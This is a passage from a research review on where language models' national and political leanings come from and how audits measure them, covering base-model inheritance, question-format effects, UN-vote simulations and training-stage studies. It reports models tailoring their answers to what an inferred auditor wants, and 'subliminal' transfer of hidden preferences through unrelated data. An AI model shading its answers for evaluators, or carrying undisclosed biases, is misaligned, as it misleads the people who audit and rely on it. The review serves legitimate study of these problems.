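Ryan and colleagues' study provides the older evidence on American norms. They compared two base models, Meta's Llama 2 and the French company Mistral's 7B model, with four chat models derived from them. For 245 survey questions, they measured how closely each model's answers matched those of people in seven countries. The base Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans than to Nigerians. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanians and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to people in China, but it barely changed relative to Germans and Australians. The other chat models moved in similar directions.

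They also tested how well the models understood American, Indian and Nigerian English. Each model read a transcript of one person giving hints while another tried to guess a secret word. The transcript stopped just before the correct guess, and the model had to name the word. Example answers from a ChatGPT-generated dataset raised the Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerians and 15.2 for Indians. The gap between dialects was about one point before post-training and grew to as much as 17 points in some models. But the base models got only 5% to 8% of the words right, which left little room for differences, so post-training may have exposed an advantage in American English that they already had.

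Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model for a chatbot called Starling. A reward model scores answers during post-training, and this one was trained on GPT-4's ratings. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in the names of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 across 21 countries. Starling's own answers did not follow this ranking. They resembled those of other models based on Mistral, while the Llama models' answers resembled one another. Starling therefore inherited much more from its base model than from the ratings, probably because post-training included few questions about countries.

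These are small models from 2023, and developers now use far more post-training. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that everything in a training source reaches the final model.

### Can a preference pass through unrelated data?

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a form of inheritance they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it also began to name cats as its favourite animal. The preference transferred when both models shared the same base model, but generally not otherwise. If political preferences can pass between models this way, a developer could inspect every line of a dataset without finding the bias.

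*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect to be much more fragile. LoRA is a training method that takes relatively little compute because it leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. A version of Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a model that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none. LoRA may not be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

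Neither team tested a preference for a country. Political leanings are more likely to spread through ordinary distillation, because the teacher model's answers express them openly. For example, a student model can learn to call Taiwan a Chinese province from answers that describe it that way.

### Did Chinese models inherit American defaults?

The American-style answers that Chinese models give on values could come from American models or from English web text. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, alleges that Chinese developers distil US models, and their early use of Llama could also have influenced these answers. But neither practice would show that Chinese models inherited American values or legal assumptions.

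Ryan and colleagues' results do not separate the two either. Three of their chat models learned from GPT-4's ratings and moved towards American opinions. Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings and moved the same way, so the shift can happen without an American model's judgements.

Researchers could test this view directly by training two copies of one Chinese base model, one on an American chatbot's answers and the other on Chinese writers' answers to the same questions. They would then ask both copies Wang and Suresh's questions about unemployment insurance and tax. If only the first assumed US rules, distillation could cause the default. If both did, the default was probably already in the base model. To find out whether a commercial model had acquired its defaults this way, researchers would also need to know what data its developer trained it on.

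### Does ancestry explain anything?

Inheritance can explain how a model acquired a bias, but not how that bias originated. If a Japanese model refuses to discuss Taiwan because Qwen does, the original cause is whatever made Qwen refuse, most likely Chinese regulation. If a Chinese model assumes American law because it learned from ChatGPT, we still need to explain why ChatGPT assumes it. Every chain of models begins with one whose bias came from steering, its training text or some other source.

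A model's ancestry affects who can fix its bias and how. Perplexity could search its own training data for political content and find nothing, because the problem lies in a model it downloaded. If Alibaba corrected the next version of Qwen, only companies that switched to it would benefit. A company that cannot wait can retrain the part it inherited or choose another base model. Someone who assumes that a Japanese company's model reflects Japanese choices may not think to ask for any of these fixes. Some models derived from Qwen are registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry, and Ito and Takaguchi advise treating that label with caution.

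Whether such biases are path-dependent also depends on how hard they are to remove. Hirundo's results suggest that removal can be easy for decision models, while the Swedish agency's suggest that it is harder for chatbots, which have many more ways to express a view. Where removal is easy, a bias may persist simply because nobody has looked for it.

Balafoutis, Colville and Shih want Australia and its democratic partners to make companies disclose which models theirs are built on and test them for Chinese political bias. They also recommend Western foundation models. Disclosure would help users in any country, but a Brazilian legal research service that replaced Qwen with an American model might only exchange Chinese political restrictions for American legal assumptions. It would need to test the new model for those assumptions too.

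## The view that measured national leanings depend on the test

Steering, training text and inheritance can explain a model's leaning only if the model really has one. Sceptics argue that many audits don't show that it does. An audit may force a model to take a side when it would normally stay neutral, rely on a biased judge, or treat one country's position as the zero point. The same model can therefore look pro-American on one test and close to Russia on another.

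### Forced answers and free answers

Many audits have used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that ten of twelve earlier studies had told the model it had to pick an answer. When they removed that requirement, four of their ten models never picked one, and the model that picked most often did so for only 76% of the statements. In a sample of the replies that picked no answer, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

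The scores also depended on trivial changes in wording. Asking a Mistral model how it "perceives" the statements, instead of asking for its "perspective", moved it further on the test's map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a short text, such as a blog post, GPT-3.5 and Mistral reversed their questionnaire answers on about a third of the statements, always from agreement to disagreement. A political difference is unlikely to be so regular, so much of the change probably comes from a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements or of disagreeing in essays.

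A model's answering habits can look like ideology. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that a model which always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores +4.36 on the test's authoritarian scale, which ends at +10. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and found that models which agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too, according to a review by Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) in *GYROval*. The correlation between the two kinds of item was +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. It was −0.69 to −0.82 for people, who usually disagree with the opposite of a statement they agree with.

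Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether question format shifts a model's answers by more than the national differences that audits try to detect. They asked five models 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. Either change often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same survey, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

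In their best-known example, Khan and colleagues revisited a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan. When they had the model compare eleven countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, it again ranked them. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

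The ranking is still meaningful, because a model may have learned to choose the neutral answer whenever it can and still lean one way when it can't. A chatbot can usually decline to choose, but a decision model in recruitment software has to favour one action over another. Forced-choice results are much more informative about that kind of use than about ordinary conversation.

A model's measured leaning can also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 500 divisive American survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When the user stated no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the user claimed to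 be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. Asked to describe a user who had stated no identity, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their replies. Their answers in audits may therefore be tailored to what an auditor would presumably want to hear.

Nationality seems to matter less than party. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) asked models about international conflicts and varied the user's stated nationality. The answers often changed, but the net shift towards the user's country was small and was statistically significant only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

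### Do newer models answer more steadily?

Larger and newer models tend to give steadier answers, but option order can still change them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 played survey respondents. Reversing the options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's answers to World Values Survey questions and 22.6% of Haiku's. On an American survey the figures were 9.8% and 10.8%, while repeating the same prompt changed 1.1% and 2.6%. However, *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, found that option order made little difference to its ratings.

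The order of the answer options can even decide the direction of a result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes models trained on different mixtures of opinion texts. In most cases, reversing the options also reversed how agreement changed with the mixture, so a researcher who used only one order could have reported the opposite effect from a researcher who used the other.

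Nguyen and Ahmad, whose cultural map appeared earlier, propose a check for each question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than answers differ between models. This happened in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, so even large, well-known models can give inconsistent answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality changed in 25 of 29 rewordings, though often only slightly.

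The ratio divides by the differences between models, so it is high wherever models resemble one another. A high ratio is a good reason not to rank the models or name the country nearest to each, but it gives little reason to doubt a leaning they all share, such as the one towards self-expression values.

Didenko and colleagues are more optimistic about rankings. They gave 20 models 224 everyday dilemmas with two defensible options each, and varied the subject, the model's role, the language (English or Russian) and the randomness of the output. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. However, the researchers kept the options in a fixed order, and the answer that raised a model's score came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where their program could identify it. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore rank high under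 every condition, and its rank would look reliable. A pilot found no large order effects, but the researchers did not keep its details. They plan a rerun with both orders.

Results from concrete tasks seem steadier than results from questionnaires. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt made questionnaire scores vary by 9.3% and decisions in described situations vary by 2.5%.

### How four models voted at the United Nations

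*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) replaced questionnaires with a task that governments also perform, voting on UN resolutions. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek voted on 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted without unanimity between 1946 and 2025. They received the full text of each resolution in English. They were instructed to judge only its content, not to assume that they represented any country, and to reply only with "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

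GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions and DeepSeek 37.8%. Mexico supported 92.6%, Brazil 87.5%, China 84.8% and India 82.6%. Chupilkin used two measures from international relations research to find out which countries the models resembled.

The simpler one is the S-score. It codes support as +1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1, then compares two voters:

S = 1 − (sum of squared differences) ÷ (4 × number of votes)

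Suppose a model supports three resolutions and a country votes differently on two of them.

| Resolution | Model | Country | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 4 |

The differences add up to 5, so S = 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58. Identical votes would give 1 and opposite votes 0.

This measure's weakness is that it counts voting habits as agreement. China supported 84.8% of the resolutions, so a program that supported every resolution without reading it would score between 0.85 and 0.96 with China, depending on how often China abstained. GPT-5's score with China for 2001–2025 was 0.893, which is within that range. A program that always abstained would score at least 0.75 with every country.

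The other measure is an ideal-point model, which places all voters on one line. It uses the votes to estimate together where each voter stands, how strongly each resolution separates voters at different points on the line, and where votes change from support to abstention and from abstention to opposition. Resolutions that split American allies from other countries influence the result much more than those almost everyone supports. Resolutions that return year after year keep the scale comparable over time. Zero is the average across countries and years, and the United States is near one end of the line, averaging about +2.24 for 2001–2025.

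The table shows each model's nearest match among the five permanent members of the Security Council in that period. The last column covers all years but includes only the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported.

| Model | Support, all resolutions | Nearest by S-score | Nearest by ideal point | Support where the US opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
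| GPT-5 | 97.3% | China (0.893) | Russia | 96.1% |
| Gemini | 88.5% | China (0.850) | Russia | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | China (0.838) | Russia | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | France (0.657) | France | 36.1% |

The two measures give different results for the three American models because China, like them, supports most resolutions. The S-score counts every agreement equally, while the ideal-point model gives more weight to the divisive votes, on which the American models come out slightly nearer to Russia. Their average positions were between −0.17 and +0.24, close to the average country, and they come out nearest to Russia because it happens to be the permanent member closest to that point.

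DeepSeek is nearer to France than to China mainly because it opposed 44.8% of the resolutions. China rarely opposes resolutions that the Assembly adopts, whereas the United States and some of its allies often do, so frequent opposition moves a voter towards the Western end of the line. But DeepSeek's opposition doesn't look particularly Western, because it opposed 47% of the resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported, hardly more than its overall rate. A general tendency to reject proposals would produce much the same result. Its S-score with France is also lower than the 0.75 that constant abstention would guarantee. Of the permanent members, DeepSeek resembles China least by S-score and the United States least by ideal point.

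The distance between the American models and the United States is more convincing, because both measures show it, but it still needs careful interpretation. All four models supported a resolution on the right to food that passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. They also supported a resolution on preventing an arms race in space that welcomed a draft treaty from China and Russia and that 50 states opposed. Chupilkin suggests that models respond to worthy aims in the text, while governments also weigh the legal and strategic details. The study included only adopted resolutions and used one prompt and one reply for each. Asking the models to vote on rejected drafts as well would show how much of GPT-5's support comes from a general tendency to vote yes.

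### Whom models help to gain power

The direction of a bias can also depend on the task. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 12 American and 12 Chinese models refused requests that would shift power. In some requests the user gained power at nobody's expense, in others the user wanted someone else to lose power, and in the rest the user took power from another party, for example by winning a competitor's licence. The researchers then swapped the nationalities of the user and the other party.

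When a request would reduce someone's power without giving the user any, the models' odds of refusing were 17% lower if the user was on China's side and the target was from America or an allied country than if the sides were reversed. For requests to take power, the difference was 12%, which chance could more easily explain. But when nobody would lose anything, the models refused American users slightly less often than others. Auditors would therefore judge these models anti-American or pro-American depending on whether they tested only the first kind of request or only the last.

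American and Chinese models showed this bias in the same direction on every type of request, and Martorell and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups. With twelve models in each group, they could have missed a modest difference. The bias was small, as refusal rates in the two directions differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The design answers part of the sceptics' case. Swapping two neutral countries produced no more bias than chance, and the same was true of swapping nationalities in control requests that shifted no power. If the format alone had created the bias, it should have appeared in these tests too.

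### Where to put zero

A measured leaning also depends on the baseline. The table compares five that an auditor could use.

| Baseline | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| International legal findings | Disputes that a court has decided | Courts decide few disputes, and governments may reject the ruling |
| Average of many models | Finding a model that differs from its rivals | Hides any leaning that most models share |
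| UN votes | Foreign policy | Each government has one vote, whatever its people think |
| National surveys | Everyday norms and values | Majority opinion can be wrong, and surveys go out of date |
| Panel of the users concerned | Whether answers are fair and useful to them | Small panels vary, and members have political views too |

Legal findings may settle only part of a dispute. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea, but it did not decide who owns the islands. An auditor can therefore mark a model down for saying that the tribunal upheld China's claim, but not for declining to name an owner.

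When a model is compared with the average of several models, its apparent leaning depends on which models are included. The three American models in the UN study supported 88% of resolutions on average, which makes Claude's 78% look critical. Adding DeepSeek lowers the average to 75%, and Claude is then slightly more supportive than average. The problem is worse for values, because all twenty models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Their average would make an American leaning look neutral.

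UN votes give a third-country user a baseline that neither rival power controls. On the right to food, a model that votes with the other 187 states looks neutral against this baseline, but it looks pro-Chinese if the baseline is the midpoint between the American and Chinese votes.

Measuring how well a model fits a country requires survey data from that country. Knowing that a model is closer to Americans than to Chinese people is little help in judging its fit with Kenya. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' descriptions of different countries' cultures lay close together near the middle of the scale, so a country with average values will seem well represented even if the model knows nothing about it.

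For advice and everyday norms, a panel of the users concerned is probably the best judge, because the answer has to work for them. The auditor should report how much the panelists disagree instead of reducing their votes to a single correct answer. But a panel in Manila should not decide a factual question such as what the 2016 tribunal ruled.

Facts and disputed values need different baselines. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models compare two countries' accounts of historical events and allowed them to answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong. This method is reasonable when governments accept the same events but disagree about blame. It would mislead on whether Chinese troops killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989. The killings happened, and a model that presents this as one of two equally good views is inaccurate.

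Many questions combine facts with a political dispute. Taiwan, for example, has its own elected government, army and currency, and the People's Republic has never governed it. Whether it should be a separate state is a political dispute. An auditor can expect every model to get the facts right, and then check whether it treats the positions on the dispute fairly.

A country-swap test avoids some of these choices by scoring equal treatment as zero. Abboud and colleagues described the same violation of international law twice, swapping the aggressor and the victim, and scored the difference between the replies from 0 to 15. As controls, they used invented countries and pairs such as France and Germany, which have had no recent conflict, because two long replies always differ somewhat. All seven models treated countries in tension or conflict less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

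Even here, equal treatment is not always right, because some scenarios may be less believable with the countries' roles reversed. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the tense or hostile pairs. When the researchers told the models to accept the premise, the Qwen models became more even-handed.

### When the judge is American or Chinese

A model used as a judge may bias the score with its own leaning. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. When no source was given, the models' average agreement was above 90%. All four gave lower ratings when told that the author was "a person from China".

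The effect was largest for DeepSeek, the Chinese judge. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24 percentage points compared with the blind condition, while Grok's fell by 14 and o3-mini's by 3. DeepSeek gave one text in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. The low rating therefore reflects a rule about what Chinese people should say more than a dislike of them, but either would distort an audit.

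To remove this information, Abboud and colleagues hid the author and the countries in a subset of their pairs. The scores of their main judge, the American model Claude Opus 4.5, barely changed. They also repeated the whole evaluation with GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Its scores showed 1.5 to 2.2 points more bias than Claude's for every model, but they ranked the models in almost the same order and supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. An absolute score from one judge is therefore much less reliable than a difference between conditions that both judges confirm.

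Martorell and colleagues used a DeepSeek model as judge, which could have been a problem in a study of Chinese and American models. However, the judge only had to decide whether a reply was a refusal, which leaves less room for political judgement than deciding whether a reply is fair. It matched the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 English replies, and an American judge model mostly agreed with it in all eight languages of the study.

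Judges may also favour their own answers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) checks for this by comparing each judge's ratings of its own replies with two other judges' ratings of the same replies. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own replies as even-handed 0.45 percentage points less often than the others did, so self-preference was not a problem there.

Agreement between an American and a Chinese model acting as judges is weaker evidence than it seems. The high blind ratings in Germani and Spitale's study suggest that models from different countries rate much the same things as reasonable. If both judges rate American office manners as normal, neither will flag them as a bias, and only readers from the country concerned are likely to notice it.

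### Findings that survive a change of format

Strong preferences usually keep their direction when the test changes. Bladon and Bent let seven models explain themselves before choosing between countries. Six leaned the same way as in the forced-choice probe, and the seventh was close to neutral in both. Leanings that many models share are also fairly stable. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), reordering the options changed the choices of all six models, but no order made them choose as people did.

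Comparisons with a control hold up well, because a habit such as agreeing or picking the first option affects both sides. Abboud and colleagues used such a comparison to find extra unevenness for countries in conflict, and the result persisted with a second judge.

Much of the sceptics' criticism does not apply to tests of ordinary replies, although the size of the effect can still vary a great deal. Chinese models used American rules far more often when Wang and Suresh demanded a single answer than when they did not. The American default also appears in replies to real users' questions, and only tests that use such questions can show much about how often a user would meet it. Ablove and colleagues recorded blocked answers directly, a measure that depends even less on interpretation.

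The least reliable results are exact positions on a cultural map, which country a model is closest to, and gaps of a few points between models. For example, the difference of two percentage points in propaganda between DeepSeek and OpenAI's model came from one set of questions and one judge, and could easily disappear with different questions or a different judge.

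## Does the leaning arise in pretraining or afterwards?

When a leaning holds up in several formats, knowing at which stage of training it first appeared helps to identify its cause. Corpus bias comes from the pretraining text, so it should already be present in the base model. Steering by a developer should mostly appear later, because post-training costs much less and gives closer control over individual answers. The division isn't exact, since China's rules also cover pretraining text, Tilde deleted Russian pages before it trained its model, and post-training data can contain a leaning the developer never noticed. But if the base model's answers favour neither of two countries and the finished assistant's answers favour one, the mix of text on the web is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

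Many developers of open-weight models publish both versions, so outsiders can put the same questions to each.

### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent, at Duke University, did this in May 2026 with seven pairs of models, three from Western companies (Mistral, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 4) and four from Chinese companies (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 and Zhipu's GLM 4). They wrote 79 short scenes about disputes such as border clashes, cyberattacks and trade pressure. Each scene has two blanks for country names, which they filled from a list of eight countries (28 possible country pairs): Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela.

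In one version of the airspace scene, a Chinese military aircraft enters Japan's airspace and Japan shoots it down. In the other, the countries swap roles. A model may blame intruders more than defenders, and the order of the countries' names may also affect its scores. Averaging the two scores cancels both effects.

Asking which country acted *less* justifiably should then reverse the result, so that a score of +2.0 for China becomes about −2.0. Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 scenes where the answers reversed in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language. A looser threshold kept 75 scenes and gave effects in the same direction.

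The table shows the scores of the Chinese models on English prompts. Positive numbers favour China.

| Model | Base model | After post-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model gave odds of about 1.2 to 1 against China, which chance could explain. The chat version gave odds of 18 to 1 in China's favour, a roughly 21-fold rise. The three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Post-training therefore moved all the models but Yi, six of the seven, towards what Bladon and Bent count as the developer's side.

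For the Western models, a shift towards "the developer's side" only means a shift away from China. On English prompts, the chat version of the French model Mistral scored −1.46 for France, its home country. All three Western models disfavoured China least when the other country was the United States, although a model biased towards America would disfavour China most in that case. Their shifts look more like a general bias against China than a bias towards a home country. Qwen's preference for China also varied with the other country. It was above +4 against Japan and the United States but only +0.78 against Indonesia, so an Indonesian user who tested Qwen only on disputes with Indonesia would find a fairly small bias.

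Bladon and Bent then replaced the real countries with eight invented ones. Four names sounded Chinese (Zhaodong), English (Bretherland), Arabic (Al-Nuriyah) or Slavic (Korvachev), and the other four had no obvious origin. Qwen's chat version favoured Zhaodong most (+0.88) and Bretherland least (−1.03). Mistral's favoured Bretherland most and scored Zhaodong well below neutral. No model can have learned how an invented country behaves, so the sound of the name seems to have been enough to produce the leaning, although Zhaodong is also a real city in north-eastern China. The result also suggests that the leaning doesn't come entirely from post-training. Alibaba's example answers almost certainly never mention Bretherland, so Qwen must have relied on associations between names and cultures that it learned mostly in pretraining.

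Instructing Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference from about +3.1 to +1.7, so a company that builds a product on Qwen could not rely on such an instruction alone to remove the preference.

### How strong is the evidence?

Six of the seven models moved as predicted, which is weak evidence of a pattern, because seven coin tosses would give at least six on the same side one time in eight (p = 0.125). A second test, which takes account of the size of each shift, gave p = 0.032. Both tests include GLM, whose base model strongly disfavoured China and treated countries far more unequally than the other base models did. Bladon and Bent suspect that its training had already included instruction data. They leave it out when they describe base models as nearly neutral, but they count it among the six. Without it, five of six models moved as predicted, and six coin tosses would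 give at least five on the same side more than one time in five.

Only Qwen ended up clearly in China's favour. Baichuan's final score is too close to zero to show a preference either way, and the scores of GLM and Yi are below zero. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training changed Qwen's measured preference, but much weaker evidence about Chinese developers in general.

A neutral score is also hard to interpret for a base model. Chat models have learned to answer multiple-choice questions, but a base model may put nearly all its probability on the letters A and B, as six of the seven did, without connecting either letter to the country it stands for. It would then score close to zero whatever it had learned about China. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may have made an existing bias visible to their test instead of creating it. They argue that Qwen counts against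 this because the test found a strong preference in its chat version, but that result only shows that the test works on the chat version.

Qwen's preference for China also shrank when the model could reason first, falling from +2.91 to +0.84 (odds of about 2.3 to 1) after a sentence or two of explanation. Its actual choices barely favoured China, averaging +0.03 on a scale where +1 means choosing China every time, because Qwen tended to choose option B. It wrote that China's action seemed more justified when China was B, and said the same of Indonesia when Indonesia was B.

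Reasoning had the opposite effect on two other models. GLM's score fell from −0.10 to −2.47 and Gemma's from −1.01 to −4.65. GLM is one of the three Chinese models that post-training had moved towards China, but it leaned strongly against China when it explained its answers.

Bladon and Bent chose models small enough to run on a single graphics card, so their study provides little evidence about the largest current models. Their scenes also leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, the subjects on which China's rules give developers the clearest reason to intervene. On such subjects, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 differ sharply in their internal activity, while those of Llama 2 do not.

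### What pretraining contributes

In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, additional pretraining on scripted news made answers more favourable to China's government. This is compatible with Bladon and Bent's evidence that bias comes from post-training, because the two studies varied different stages. Waight and colleagues changed only the pretraining text, while Bladon and Bent compared each base model with its own chat version, which had the same pretraining. Each study shows that the stage it varied can matter, but doesn't measure how much the other stage contributes.

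A base model may also have learned opposing views without favouring either. If its training text contains both Beijing's and Tokyo's accounts of a dispute, it can continue an article written from either side, and a question with no such context may produce a score near zero. Post-training teaches it to answer in one consistent voice, which may be closer to one side's account. In that case, state media would supply some of the arguments and phrases, and post-training would affect which of them the assistant uses. This explanation would fit both studies, but neither tested it.

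Ryan and colleagues found that chat models rank countries much as their base models do, which is harder to reconcile with a purely post-training origin. They calculated the probability each model assigned to a sentence, such as one about the best flag, with different countries filled in, rather than asking the model to choose a letter. This method works on base models as well as chat models. Judgments about flags are very different from judgments about military incidents, but the result still supports the suspicion that a multiple-choice test can miss preferences in a base model.

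### Shifts that the developer did not plan

Even if a preference first appears in post-training, the developer may not have intended it. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell from their data whether the preference was deliberate or a side effect of training a model to be helpful or harmless. They also cannot tell which part of post-training is responsible, because the companies disclose too little about it.

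Side effects of this kind can be large. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. In one version, the answers favoured free markets and low public spending. They were factually defensible, used dry academic language, named no party or politician and passed OpenAI's screening. The trained model moved to the right on subjects the data never mentioned, such as criminal justice and the environment. Left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. A more practical set of only 62 questions on business and finance had a similar effect.

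Part of the change was a general loss of caution. After training on right-leaning economics, the model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invite hard-right views, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invite hard-left views.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without training it. Its answers moved in the same direction, but less far. GPT-4.1 had evidently already linked opinions on taxes with opinions on crime, and the extra training strengthened the link. A similar process could affect national leanings. A developer might train a model to speak respectfully of China's leaders, as the rules require, and find that it also sides with China in an airspace dispute. No one would have planned the second effect, but it would result from a deliberate choice. This is a guess, because Graham and colleagues studied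 left-right leanings rather than national ones.

The direction of a shift is also an unreliable guide to intent. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 with three models that other groups had adapted from it: Lapa and MamayLM, meant for Ukrainian users, and Saiga, meant for Russian users. They gave each model ten pairs of opposing claims, such as whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation or one people with the Russians, and had it divide 100% between the two claims in each pair. When asked in Russian to weigh the arguments in detail, Saiga gave the position that contradicts the Russian state's narrative the highest average share, 78%, and Lapa gave it the lowest, 50.5%. MamayLM gave it 77.5% and Gemma 70%.

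Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text included Russian-language rebuttals of these claims, while Lapa's contained little political argument, but they did not examine either dataset. Some of the percentages are also unreliable. Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was "significantly stronger", then gave that position 35%. When the same question was phrased conversationally, it gave 75%. Ten questions are too few to rank these models with any confidence, but the results do show that an adapted model need not lean the way its makers or users would expect.

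A developer can also pick up another company's restrictions by accident. *R1dacted* (2025) found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model can pass, imperfectly, to models trained on R1's answers. In a comparison of base and chat versions, such a model would seem to have acquired its bias in post-training, even though its developer may never have thought about Chinese politics.

### Following a model through every stage

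Comparing only the first and last versions of a model doesn't show how it changed in between. Bladon and Bent recommend using a fully open model's checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, is the usual choice because its developers publish the training data as well as the checkpoints. A tester can find the checkpoint where a preference appears and then look at the text the model was learning from at that point.

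Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used OLMo 3 in this way for eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They tested the model with 239 statements from European voting guides, rewording each one many times. The base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, mostly to the left, though two of its eight stances were too weak to distinguish from neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the pretraining text and by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers for post-training, though the post-training data contained less political content overall.

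The model's stances closely matched those in its training data, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. This doesn't show which stage was responsible, because the datasets all lean the same way on each issue, so a model that matches one will match the others too. The study also covers only eight issues, all the texts are in English, and none of the issues involves choosing between countries. It still shows that a base model can have measurable political leanings, which makes it less safe to assume that Qwen's base model had none.

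The largest study of this kind, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), tested more than 780 checkpoints of OLMo 2 and other small open models. It gave each checkpoint pairs of sentences, such as one saying that Italy is full of lazy people and another that it is full of diligent people, and recorded how often the model assigned the stereotype a higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. It then stayed fairly stable through post-training, with small changes for some kinds of stereotype.

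These tests measure stereotypes based on traits such as gender, race, religion, physical appearance and nationality, but not whether a model sides with one government over another. A model could learn early in training that people call Italians lazy and still not favor either Italy or France in a trade dispute. The results from Yahia and colleagues therefore don't refute the finding about Qwen, but they do count against any general claim that bias originates in post-training.

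The disagreement may come partly from the methods. Yahia and colleagues and Ryan and colleagues both measured the probability a model assigns to whole sentences, and both found preferences in base models that post-training barely changed. Bladon and Bent had models choose a letter and found almost nothing in most base models. Someone could easily check this by running the airspace scene on the same base models and comparing the probability of "China acted more justifiably" with that of "Japan acted more justifiably". If Qwen's base model assigned a higher probability to the first sentence, its neutral score when choosing letters would be misleading.

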